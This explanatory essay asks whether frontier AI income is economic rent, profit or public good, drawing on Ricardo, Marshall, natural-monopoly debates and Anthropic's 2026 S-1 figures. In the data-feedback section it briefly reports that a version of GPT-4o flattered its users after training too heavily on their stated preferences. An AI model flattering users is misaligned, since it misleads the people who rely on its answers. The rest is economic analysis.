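# Is frontier AI capability a form of rent, profit or public good?

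## What rent, profit and public good mean

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. These companies sell access by monthly subscription or by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. The largest sellers take in billions of dollars a year.

People disagree about what the income from frontier AI is. Some regard it as earned, because the company took a risk and built something better than what existed. Others regard it as extracted, because the company controls something that nobody else can get, such as the newest chips, or because its customers cannot easily leave. A third group sees it as a charge for something that belongs to everyone, since the models learned from text and research that millions of people produced, and a trained model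 does not wear out however many people use it. These positions rely on the economic terms profit, rent and public good, whose technical meanings are narrower than their everyday ones.

Money spent on AI passes through several layers of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan fabricate them. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. Model developers use the chips to train models and then to answer requests with the trained models, which is called inference. Application companies buy access to the models and build products on top, such as coding assistants. Some firms work at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Each layer's prices are costs to the next, so a rent that a chip maker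 collects looks like an ordinary expense in a developer's accounts. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore treats the producers of computing hardware separately from its owners, since a producer may earn a monopoly rent on a chip while the chip's buyer earns only a normal return.

### Rent

Economic rent is a payment to an input or a firm above what it takes to bring it into use and keep it there. The idea comes from farming. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo used the word only for what a tenant pays for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", not for the return on barns, drains and fences.

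Ricardo's example has three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same outlay on labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population forces farmers onto the second grade, the best land commands a rent of 10 quarters, because a farmer who pays that rent keeps 90, the same as on second-grade land rent-free. When the third grade comes into use, the rent on the best land rises to 20 and the second grade starts to earn 10, though the landlords have done nothing. On this account, rent is a result of the price of corn, not a cause of it. Ricardo argued that corn would cost just as much if every landlord gave up the rent, because the price has to cover the outlay on the worst land in use.

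Chips can earn rent as land does in Ricardo's theory. Suppose three generations of chip produce 100, 90 and 80 million tokens for the same running cost, and demand is so strong that companies keep running the oldest generation at a price that barely covers that cost. The owner of a newest-generation chip then collects the value of 20 million extra tokens. Economists call this a scarcity rent because it exists when supply cannot expand quickly enough to meet demand. A cloud provider that bought its chips before a shortage and now leases them at twice the planned price is collecting a scarcity rent.

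The comparison with land breaks down over time, because factories can make more chips. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall explained the difference by imagining a meteor shower that drops a few thousand stones harder than diamonds, all of which people pick up at once. The stones never wear out and no more can be found, so whatever they earn for their owners is rent in the strictest sense. If the stones are instead scattered and hard to find, people search until the likely find is only just worth the effort, and in the long run a stone's value settles around the cost of finding it. If the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly get more at a steady cost, their owners earn little more than interest on that cost. Marshall thought the difference between rent and interest was fundamental and yet only one of degree, and AI chips fall somewhere in the middle. They age within a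 few years and factories replace them, but new factories take years to build.

Real incomes are hard to classify because it is not always clear whether an input's supply is fixed. Korinek and Lockwood name rare earth deposits and certain unique datasets as inputs whose supply may be fixed in an AI economy, but they warn against mistaking capital that looks fixed in the short run for something truly fixed. They add that even the supply of rare earths may not be fixed, since more exploration might find more deposits.

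Marshall also coined the term quasi-rent for income that falls between rent and profit. A quasi-rent is income above running costs that lasts only until rivals catch up, and that the owner may need to recover an earlier investment. Investors will pay for a machine only if they expect a normal return, but once it is built, it earns whatever the market will pay, regardless of its original cost. A developer's income this year from a model it finished training last year, after paying for the chips and electricity that run it, is a quasi-rent. This income looks like a surplus if the cost of training is ignored.

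An owner earns monopoly rent, by contrast, because something keeps rivals out or because customers cannot easily leave. A developer collects it if it raises its price and keeps its customers only because rewriting their software for another model would cost them more than the increase. A single seller does not necessarily earn monopoly rent. In Marshall's story, if one authority owns all the stones and works each as hard as it profitably can, it earns the same scarcity rent that competing owners would have earned. Some of its income is monopoly rent if it holds stones back to raise the price of their services.

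### Profit

Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs in the company's books, such as wages, electricity, interest on loans and wear on equipment. Economic profit also subtracts the normal return, which is what the owners could have earned elsewhere at the same risk. Say a fund puts $100 million into an AI data centre and could have earned 8 percent a year on an equally risky project. If the data centre reports an accounting profit of $8 million for the year, its economic profit is zero, because the other project would have earned the same.

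Research spending widens the gap between the two measures. American accounting rules generally require a company to record research as a cost in the year it spends the money, although the research may earn income for years afterwards. A developer that spends more on each new model than on the last can therefore report a loss while the model it already sells brings in far more than it cost. A company can also overstate its profit by reporting a high margin on a model without counting the cost of training it.

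Innovation profit, also called Schumpeterian profit, is the temporary gain from being first with something better. The second name comes from Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as an evolutionary process of "creative destruction" in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950). For example, the first developer whose model can finish a day's programming work unsupervised will be able to charge a premium until others match it.

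Innovators usually keep little of the value they create. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the American nonfarm economy have captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War. He estimated that their share starts at 7 percent and then shrinks. At 2.2 percent, $1 billion of innovation profit would correspond to roughly $45 billion of total benefit, nearly all of it going to customers and other firms. The figure is an average over many industries and decades, so AI developers could be keeping a much larger share, or a smaller one.

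Whether innovation profit is a kind of rent depends on what the innovator would have done without it. Korinek and Lockwood define rent as any return above what it takes to induce an activity. If a developer trained a model only because it hoped for a temporary premium, the premium was part of the inducement and not rent. But if it would have trained the same model for half the premium, the other half was rent. Nobody can directly observe what the developer would have done for less, which is one reason economists can agree on these definitions and still disagree about how they apply to OpenAI.

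### Public goods

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others ("non-rival") and that nobody can stop others from using ("non-excludable"). Textbooks usually credit Paul Samuelson, who gave public goods a mathematical definition in 1954. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, instead traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave, who was the first to use both criteria together, in 1969. The standard two-by-two table based on these criteria first appeared in a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave. James Buchanan had by then described club goods, which are non-rival but available only to people who pay. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, which people use up but cannot easily stop others from using.

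| | Easy to shut people out | Hard to shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: food, cars, **AI chips** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater |
| **Non-rival** | Club goods: theatres, **secret model weights**, **paid access to a model** | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, **published weights**, **published research ideas** |

Chips are clearly private goods, because work running on a chip keeps other work off it and the owner can exclude other users. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are a computer file that can be copied without taking anything away from the original. While the developer keeps the file secret, the weights are a club good with a single member.

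Paid access is partly rival, because any number of people can use the same weights but the chips that run them have limited capacity. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) define a rivalry threshold, the number of users at which a service becomes congested. They measure non-rivalry as the threshold divided by the sum of the threshold and the number of users, so a service scores close to one when it has few users and a half when the number of users equals the threshold. Below the threshold, another subscriber doesn't affect the others. Above it, replies slow down, the developer starts rationing, and the club good begins to resemble a private one.

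A training trick that only one laboratory knows is a club good, and it becomes a public good when someone publishes it. The Ostroms expected such changes and held that excludability and rivalry come in degrees. *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022) stresses that both depend on the technology and institutions of the day, so a new way of excluding people can turn a public good into another kind of good. In AI the decision often lies with the developer. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 model, but withheld those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. On an index that Zhang and Zhang built from non-rivalry, openness and benefits to outsiders, OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4. The exact scores depend on how one weights the three parts, but the release decisions alone show the move away from openness.

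Published weights fit the definition of a public good best, but only loosely. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes a pure public good as one that additional people can consume at no extra cost, and calls that definition highly restrictive. A downloaded model costs something to run every time. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that users also need hosting, engineering skill and further training to make the weights useful. It compares the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that an ordinary reader can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books are a public good but the guide is not, so the paper calls frontier models "impure public goods" or club goods.

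"Public good" describes a good, while "rent" and "profit" describe income, so both kinds of term can apply to the same model. A secret model is non-rival, and its owner may be earning a monopoly rent from it. If the owner publishes the weights, the sales income may disappear while a cloud provider collects a scarcity rent on the chips that run the model. Showing that a model is non-rival therefore doesn't show whether its developer is overpaid.

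Because a model is non-rival, charging for it excludes some people who would be worth serving. If an answer costs one cent to produce and sells for three, a person to whom it is worth two cents goes without, though serving that person would have left everyone better off. Yet the two-cent margin also pays for training. Without it, the developer needs another source of money, and voluntary contributions run into a problem that Musgrave described in a 1939 footnote and economists now call free riding. When there are many contributors, one of them paying less hardly changes the service, so each has reason to pay less, and if they all do, the service shrinks.

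### A developer with $10 billion of revenue

Consider an invented developer with the following year, in billions of dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Cost of serving customers | −4 |
| Spending on the next model | −4 |
| Accounting profit | 2 |
| Normal return to investors | −1 |
| Economic profit | 1 |

The last $1 billion is the part in dispute, and the same figures are compatible with several different stories about it.

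Perhaps the developer leased its chips before a shortage, and the capacity it pays $4 billion for would now cost $5 billion. The $1 billion difference is then a scarcity rent attached to the lease, which the developer could collect by subletting the chips, without selling any tokens. Checking the current rental price of the same chips would confirm this. The surplus should also shrink when new chip factories open, even if no rival improves its model.

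Or perhaps the developer pays the going rate for chips, and a rival offers an equally capable model for a tenth less. At that price, the same sales would bring in $9 billion, leaving no surplus. If customers stay anyway because they have built their software and habits around the first model, the $1 billion is a monopoly rent. The best evidence is how many customers leave when an equal and cheaper model appears, and what switching costs them. Idle chips would also suggest a monopoly rent, since the developer might be holding back output as Marshall's stone-owner could, but they are weaker evidence because any sensible firm keeps spare capacity for busy hours.

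In the third story, chips are at market price and customers can leave freely, but the developer's engineers have found a way to answer requests with a fifth fewer chips. Rivals spend $5 billion to do what this company does for $4 billion, and their costs set the price. The $1 billion difference is innovation profit. Evidence for it would be higher serving costs at rivals and a gain that fades as they learn the method. If rivals catch up and the surplus stays, it has another source, most likely customers who came for the better model and now find it too expensive to leave.

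There may also be no surplus. The $4 billion went on the next model, but this year's revenue came from the current one, which the developer paid for earlier. If the current model cost $5 billion and lasts a year, replacing the $4 billion with that sum reduces economic profit to zero. If it cost $2 billion, economic profit is $3 billion. The table's profit figure is right only if spending on the next model roughly equals the value that the current one loses over the year. The $6 billion left after serving costs is a quasi-rent, and how much of it the developer needs depends on training bills that the year's figures leave out. In a price war, the developer would keep serving customers even if revenue fell close to the $4 billion cost of serving them, because the training money is already spent, but it would not train another model on those terms. Marshall saw factories run like this for a year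 or more, with the fixed plant working "for nothing".

Luck complicates the calculation further. Suppose two developers started with the same money and the same odds, and one finished $1 billion above the normal return while the other finished $1 billion below it. Together, their investors earned exactly the normal return, and nobody could have expected more beforehand. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish true rents, which an investor could expect in advance, from quasi-rents, which turn out to be a fair return on a risky bet. Classifying the winner's $1 billion therefore requires the losers' accounts as well, over several years. Marshall disapproved of company promoters who sold shares on the strength of one abnormally good year, when some solid firms earned 50 percent on their capital but were only making up for the lean years before and after.

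## What economic models predict about the returns to frontier AI

The hypothetical developer's $1 billion could be a rent, a reward or an artifact of the accounting, and one company's books for one year aren't enough to tell which. Economists also approach the question by modeling how a market works, including what its inputs cost and how its customers choose, and then working out what its firms should earn. In frontier AI, the mechanisms that matter most are the fixed cost of training, the data that users generate, the scarcity of chips and skilled people, and the race to be first. These mechanisms have very different implications for how long a surplus should last.

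### The fixed cost of training

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and then pays a little for each request. Costs of this kind can make an industry a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market for less than two firms could together. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two firms would produce.

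Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, that running it costs $2 per million tokens, and that customers want a quadrillion tokens a year. One firm can serve them for $3 billion. Two firms together need $4 billion, because both have to pay for training. The second training run is wasteful no matter how large the market grows, as long as the running cost per token doesn't rise with a firm's size.

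Suppose two firms have trained equally good models and split the market at $3 per million tokens. Each takes in $1.5 billion, spends $1 billion on running its model and has $500 million left towards its training costs. A firm that cut its price to $2.99 would win every customer and have nearly $1 billion left. Its rival would then cut to $2.98, and the cuts would stop only at $2, the cost of running the model, where neither firm recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

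A firm that trains first may therefore never face a rival. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that a potential entrant knows the incumbent would respond by cutting its price to running cost. So the entrant stays out, and the incumbent can charge more than $3, the price that just covers training and running. The margin between the $2 running cost and $3 is a quasi-rent that repays the training bill, and anything above $3 is monopoly rent.

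The same cost structure can thus produce a price war or a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found a price war but worried about monopoly. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 led by a wide margin. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra concluded from this that anyone willing to spend enough could contest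 the market.

Korinek and Vipra worried that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, and extending that trend would lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. They thought rising costs had already contributed to the disappearance of some smaller labs, such as Inflection AI, most of whose staff Microsoft hired in March 2024 in a deal that included a $650 million licence. They compared the AI market to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where entrants lost money for years because each hoped to be one of the few survivors, and the survivors went on to collect monopoly rents. If the comparison holds, the low prices of 2024 are a poor guide to later rents. But the market for AI is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether it would grow faster than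 training costs.

The case for concentration would look wrong if training costs kept tripling while five or six labs still matched one another year after year and all recovered what they spent. The Bertrand model would look wrong if equally good models were on sale and prices stayed well above running cost. In that case, customers must care about something besides price and quality, or the labs have found a way to avoid undercutting each other.

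### Feedback from users' data

Chatbot users produce conversations, corrections and ratings. If the developer can use these to improve the model, the better model attracts more users, who supply more data, and a small lead could grow until rivals can't catch up. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when this happens. Their model applies to any product that improves with data from its customers, such as Google Maps or speech recognition.

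In one model, two firms with the same running costs compete on price over an endless series of periods. Each product has a basic value to customers plus a value from learning, which rises with the number of customers the firm has already served, usually up to a ceiling. All customers choose the better deal, so one firm serves the whole market in each period. In the basic version of the model, that firm learns from its customers, starts the next period further ahead and so wins every later period.

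The firm with more data doesn't necessarily win the first period, though. A firm that expects to learn a lot from its customers will sell to them below cost, and the firm that can afford to do this most generously is the one with the higher value of

s + (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …]

Here s is the basic value of the product, N is the number of periods the firm has won so far, and f(N) is the value its learning has added by then. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. The whole expression is a weighted average of the value the product would have in each period from now on if the firm kept all the customers.

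Suppose an incumbent has learned everything it can from its customers, which adds $10 of value per customer. An entrant has the same basic product and has learned nothing yet, but its better algorithm would add $7 after one period of serving customers and $14 from then on. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the entrant's discounted average is $11.97, so it takes the market even though its product is $10 worse today. If its learning instead added $5 after one period and $10 from then on, its average would be $8.55, and it would need a basic product at least $1.45 better to win. If firms are less patient, with δ at 0.5, even the entrant with the better algorithm averages only $5.25, and the incumbent keeps its customers.

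Two identical firms that start level spend the entire value of winning on discounts, so the winner earns nothing above its costs over its whole life. Its high prices in later years would look like monopoly rent to anyone who hadn't seen the early losses. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a lasting surplus needs an advantage that the rival can't match, such as a head start in data or a better way of learning from it. The firm with the advantage must also be able to offer discounts. If both firms had to give their products away in every period, customers would choose whichever was better at the time, and an entrant that learned faster could lose to a firm that learned more slowly.

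As long as firms can discount, the winner is also the firm that creates the most value in total. Tipping becomes harmful when customers have to guess what other customers will do. Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen when a product learns both from its users as a group and from each one separately. An assistant that remembers a customer's files and preferences is hard to leave, so a new customer cares how good it will be in several years, which depends on how many other people join. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the incumbent, they all choose it, even over a better rival. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits in this way, even though users can easily switch to Bing.

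*Is knowledge power?* (2021) lists reasons why customer data may protect a firm less than its managers hope. Smart thermostats learn a household's habits quickly, so Nest, the first maker, soon faced serious rivals. By contrast, more data remains valuable for self-driving cars, because rare events such as dust storms matter a great deal and the last fraction of a percent of accuracy is worth more than the first 90 percent. Data also protects a firm less if it goes out of date, if rivals can buy a substitute, or if they can see the improvements and copy them. According to a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

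So far, chat models don't seem to have a strong feedback loop in which more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that user data was not the main source of improvement in language models. The rise of xAI is further evidence against a strong loop because it started with no users of its own, although it could draw on Musk's social network X. The loop would be more plausible if the labs with the most users kept pulling ahead on tasks where only users can tell whether an answer is right.

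### Scarce chips and scarce people

So far we have taken the developer's costs as given, but some of those costs are rents that other people collect. If there are too few advanced chips, their owners earn a scarcity rent, much as Ricardo's landlords did. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks whether that rent can last once AI becomes very productive, and gives two answers, depending on how chips limit production.

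In one case, other inputs can partly replace chips. A simple version of Song's formula makes output equal to A × √(K × Z), where K is the number of chips, Z is spending on all other inputs, and A is productivity. In a competitive market with this formula, chip owners earn exactly as much as the other inputs do. If there are 100 chips and customers want 100 units of output, production requires spending 100 on other inputs when A is 1, so chip owners earn 100. When A doubles, spending on other inputs falls to 25, and chip owners earn 25. When A reaches 10, they earn 1. The number of chips hasn't changed, but they have become so productive that an extra one is worth very little.

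In the other case, chips put a fixed limit on output. Suppose the world's data centres can produce at most 100 million answers a day, each answer costs 1 cent to produce, and the limit keeps the price at 3 cents. The owners collect a rent of 2 cents an answer, or $2 million a day. If engineers cut the running cost to a tenth of a cent, the price stays at 3 cents because the number of answers hasn't changed, and the rent rises to $2.9 million a day. In Song's simulations, which use invented figures, the rent on a replaceable stock of chips falls from about 64 to almost nothing, while the rent under a fixed limit rises from about 446 to 607.

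The first result also depends on customers not using more as output gets cheaper. If they doubled their use each time productivity doubled, the chip owners in the formula would keep earning 100. How long real chips earn rent therefore depends on whether demand for tokens keeps up with the number of tokens that installed chips can produce, which grows when factories ship more chips and when engineers write better software.

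Rent can also end up entirely outside the AI industry. When AI services get cheaper and people spend less on them in total, they have more money to bid for things in fixed supply, such as well-placed land. In Song's model, the rent on such things rises if and only if total spending on the automated good falls. For example, if the price of AI services halves from $1 to $0.50 per unit and use rises from 100 to 150 units, spending falls from $100 to $75 and landowners gain. If use instead rises to 300 units, spending rises to $150 and they lose.

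Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, as chips are. They take years to train, so a surge in demand raises their salaries much faster than their number, and Korinek and Vipra described the resulting pay as exorbitant. Part of what a developer counts as a cost is therefore a scarcity rent that goes to its staff. Korinek and Vipra also saw a danger in depending on a single supplier. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing its own models, which gave it the means to squeeze a customer that was also a competitor.

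*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy where robots and AI gradually take over work. Firms can always build more robots, so the robots' owners earn only a competitive return, while whoever owns the intellectual property in the AI model earns a lasting rent. In the simulation, a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, pays this rent abroad as a licence fee worth about an eighth of its output. The fee reaches a quarter of output if the owner's pricing power grows as automation spreads, and nearly half in the most extreme runs.

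However, Wossnig assumes the size of that fee, so the simulation shows how the fee affects ownership and inequality but not whether it would survive competition. Song instead assumes that the automated sector prices competitively, while acknowledging that market power could keep prices above cost. A glut of chips would help show which assumption is closer to the truth. If chip rents fell and token prices fell with them, that would point to scarce computing as the source of the surplus, whereas if token prices hardly moved, the surplus would belong to the owners of the models.

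### Races to be first

In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction" into a mathematical model. In their model, a firm that invents something better replaces the previous leader and earns monopoly profits until another invention replaces it. Firms invest in research to win those profits, but they have less reason to invest if they expect rivals' research to end the monopoly sooner. For example, if a lead in AI brought in $2 billion a month, it would be worth $12 billion if it lasted six months and $6 billion if it lasted three.

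Korinek and Stiglitz argue that whether an inventor earns a rent depends on who else could have tried to innovate. When only a few people or firms are able to, their income generally exceeds what the innovation cost them, and the excess is rent. When many equally skilled firms can enter, they keep entering until the expected rent is zero. The outcomes can still be extremely unequal, with one or two very large winners and many losers.

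Imagine five labs that each spend $10 billion on a model. One of them, and each has the same one-in-five chance, will produce the best model and earn $55 billion from it, and the other four will earn nothing. The winner reports a profit of $45 billion and the losers report losses of $10 billion each. Beforehand, though, each lab could expect revenue of $11 billion, a fifth of the prize, and so a profit of $1 billion. If the race lasts a year and investors could have earned 8 percent elsewhere at the same risk, $800 million of that is the normal return, which leaves an expected rent of $200 million per lab. Changing the number of entrants leaves the winner's accounts exactly as they were:

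| Labs in the race | Winner's profit ($ billion) | Each lab's expected profit beforehand ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | 1 |
| 6 | 45 | −0.83 |

If anyone can enter the race, only five labs would do so, because a sixth would expect to lose money. A lone lab protected from competition would report the same $45 billion, and nearly all of it would be rent. Small differences in ability also create rent. If one lab has a 21.2 percent chance of winning and the other four have 19.7 percent each, the four still have reason to enter, because each expects a profit of $835 million, just above the normal return. The better lab expects $1.66 billion, and the $825 million difference is a rent on its skill.

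The prize can also far exceed the benefit to customers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that some of an innovator's income may be profit that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. If the second-best lab would have finished an equally good model a month later, the winner gave customers only one extra month of use but took the entire $55 billion.

Real races come one after another, and winning one may improve a lab's odds in the next. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. AI models help write software and do research, so a lab with a better internal model than its rivals can build its next model faster. Google said in 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code. As long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage keeps growing. Korinek and Vipra thought that if a model could eventually improve itself without human help,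 the leader could gain a large monopoly. Labs that believed this would be willing to lose money on the current race.

If these races are open to new labs, the labs' combined income over several rounds, failures included, should roughly equal what they spent plus a normal return. If it is well above that and no new labs enter, something is keeping them out. If one lab won every round, that would be a sign of the feedback loop or of greater skill.

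### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

These mechanisms bear on a dispute over whether one company will end up with the whole market. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly and that governments should act before one company dominates. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They first argue that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to satisfy the cost condition for a natural monopoly. For example, one ping-pong ball factory might supply the world, but if demand outgrows its capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could.

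Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but "fast following", or training one as good as last year's best, is cheap. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good costs far less to train. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, which clearly outperformed it, for just over $5 million. In Goldstein and Salib's analogy, if the price of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a railway company that spent a fortune on its line would have faced a cheap competitor within a few years.

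Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the DeepSeek figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible, and add that OpenAI's figure has the same gap. Korinek and Vipra wrote before Goldstein and Salib's essay appeared, but their numbers support a better reply, which is that the leader's spending is also rising. If frontier spending triples each year while the cost of matching a given model falls by about two thirds, a company one year behind can match last year's model for roughly a ninth of what the leader is now spending. That keeps the market for last year's abilities competitive but doesn't make the newest model cheaper to match. The dispute therefore depends on how much customers will pay for what only the newest models can do, and how quickly followers catch up.

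Goldstein and Salib think that training costs are small relative to the market they open up. They compare a training cost of $1 billion and running costs of around $5 billion with more than $10 billion of revenue, which roughly matches OpenAI in 2025. But a lab has to pay for a new model every year or so, and Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out the earlier trial runs. Goldstein and Salib concede that the frontier companies operate at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. The two sides disagree about whether that spending is an optional investment in the future or a cost of staying in the market.

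Goldstein and Salib's argument about data rests on a change in how labs train models. Until late 2024, labs improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. Since then the most important method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The scarce input is well-designed problems and simulated environments, and Goldstein and Salib call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". They argue that too much user data can even do harm, and take the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which OpenAI had to deal with in April 2025, as a sign of what happens when a lab trains too heavily on what people say they like. They allow that user data could matter again if models learn physical trades by directing people over video.

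This is a strong argument against the idea that the biggest user base produces the best model, but it doesn't address other kinds of advantage. An assistant that has adapted to one customer is hard for that customer to leave, even if the lab never trains on anybody's data. Korinek and Vipra add that people tend to stay with the product they know, which makes a rival's job much harder. The intelligence feedback loop also requires no users. Goldstein and Salib argue against a single winner because customers' tastes differ. Someone may prefer Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics and pay for both. These differences leave room for several firms, though each can then charge its loyal customers somewhat more than the running cost.

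Goldstein and Salib's last argument accepts that AI companies may have some market power but holds that this could be good. On their reading of Aghion and Howitt, innovation is fastest in a "sweet spot" where firms face enough competition to push them to innovate and earn enough to make it worthwhile. They think today's AI industry may be close to it. About four firms compete at the frontier and may earn unusually high profits there for a few months, until cheaper models catch up and the firms have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib would have governments leave the industry alone for now.

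This is hard to reconcile with the scenario they sketch in the same essay. By 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in a world economy of $672 trillion, and competition is so fierce that each keeps only 1 percent, or $100 billion. Customers pay little more than the cost of running the models. If the 1 percent is all that remains after running costs, it also has to pay for training, and it would fall far short of the cost of the trillion-dollar models that Korinek and Vipra project by extending the trend in spending. Either training has become much cheaper by then, or the companies earn a good deal more than 1 percent.

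A larger reward also doesn't always produce more innovation. If the prize in the five-lab race rose from $55 billion to $66 billion, a sixth lab would enter on the same terms as the others, and customers would pay $11 billion more for a sixth attempt at the same model. Goldstein and Salib would reply that the sixth attempt might be different, since even the best researchers disagree about which approach to AI will work. For that reason they want many companies to place large bets, and they expect most of the money to be wasted. How much of a lab's income is a necessary reward then depends on how much the labs' bets differ.

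## What company accounts show about who earns the money

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks and estimates of what a frontier lab earned. Then Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, decided to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to disclose its finances first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave the public its first detailed view of the company's finances. Anthropic added third-quarter results in November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19.

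Accounts show how much money came in and whom the company paid. They don't show why customers bought or whether investors would have put up the money for a smaller reward, and the distinction between rent and profit depends on both. The profit figure also depends on accounting rules. As in the example of the invented developer, research counts as a cost in the year of the spending. Pay in shares counts as a cost too, although no cash leaves the company, and many firms publish a second profit figure that leaves it out. A ten-year contract to rent computers mostly stays out of the profit figure until the computers arrive, so a company's costs for the year can greatly understate what it has committed to pay.

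### Anthropic's first six months of 2026

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Computing cost it $8.95 billion, staff $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships $3.17 billion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. With smaller items, the costs of running the business came to about $17 billion, which left an operating loss of $693 million. Other measures of the same six months give very different results:

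| Measure | Result ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −80.7 | Everything, including changes in the value of notes that Anthropic issued |
| Operating result | −0.7 | Revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research and share-based pay |
| Adjusted operating result | 1.6 | The same, without share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts |
| Cash from operations | 3.9 | Cash that came in from running the business, minus cash that went out |

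*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Almost none of the loss comes from the cost of AI. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 1 percent of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it pays nobody. Anthropic's paper losses therefore grew as its prospects looked better, while its investors recorded gains. In a single quarter, Amazon wrote up its holdings in private companies by $12.3 billion, mostly because of its Anthropic stock (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

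The adjusted profit of $1.6 billion is harder to dismiss, but it makes Anthropic look more profitable than it is because it leaves out $2.3 billion of costs, much of it pay. If Anthropic stopped giving shares to its researchers, it would have to offer them more cash or lose them to rivals. Part of that pay is probably also scarcity rent, so the adjusted figure leaves out some of what researchers gain from the company's success.

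The cash figure also needs care. Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to timing, since customers paid it before it had to pay some of its own bills. It also owns little equipment. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital goods in the half-year, because other companies own the data centres it uses.

The most useful way to look for rent is to separate the cost of serving customers from all other costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave a quasi-rent of $13.9 billion. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, which can't be right if all computing cost $8.95 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

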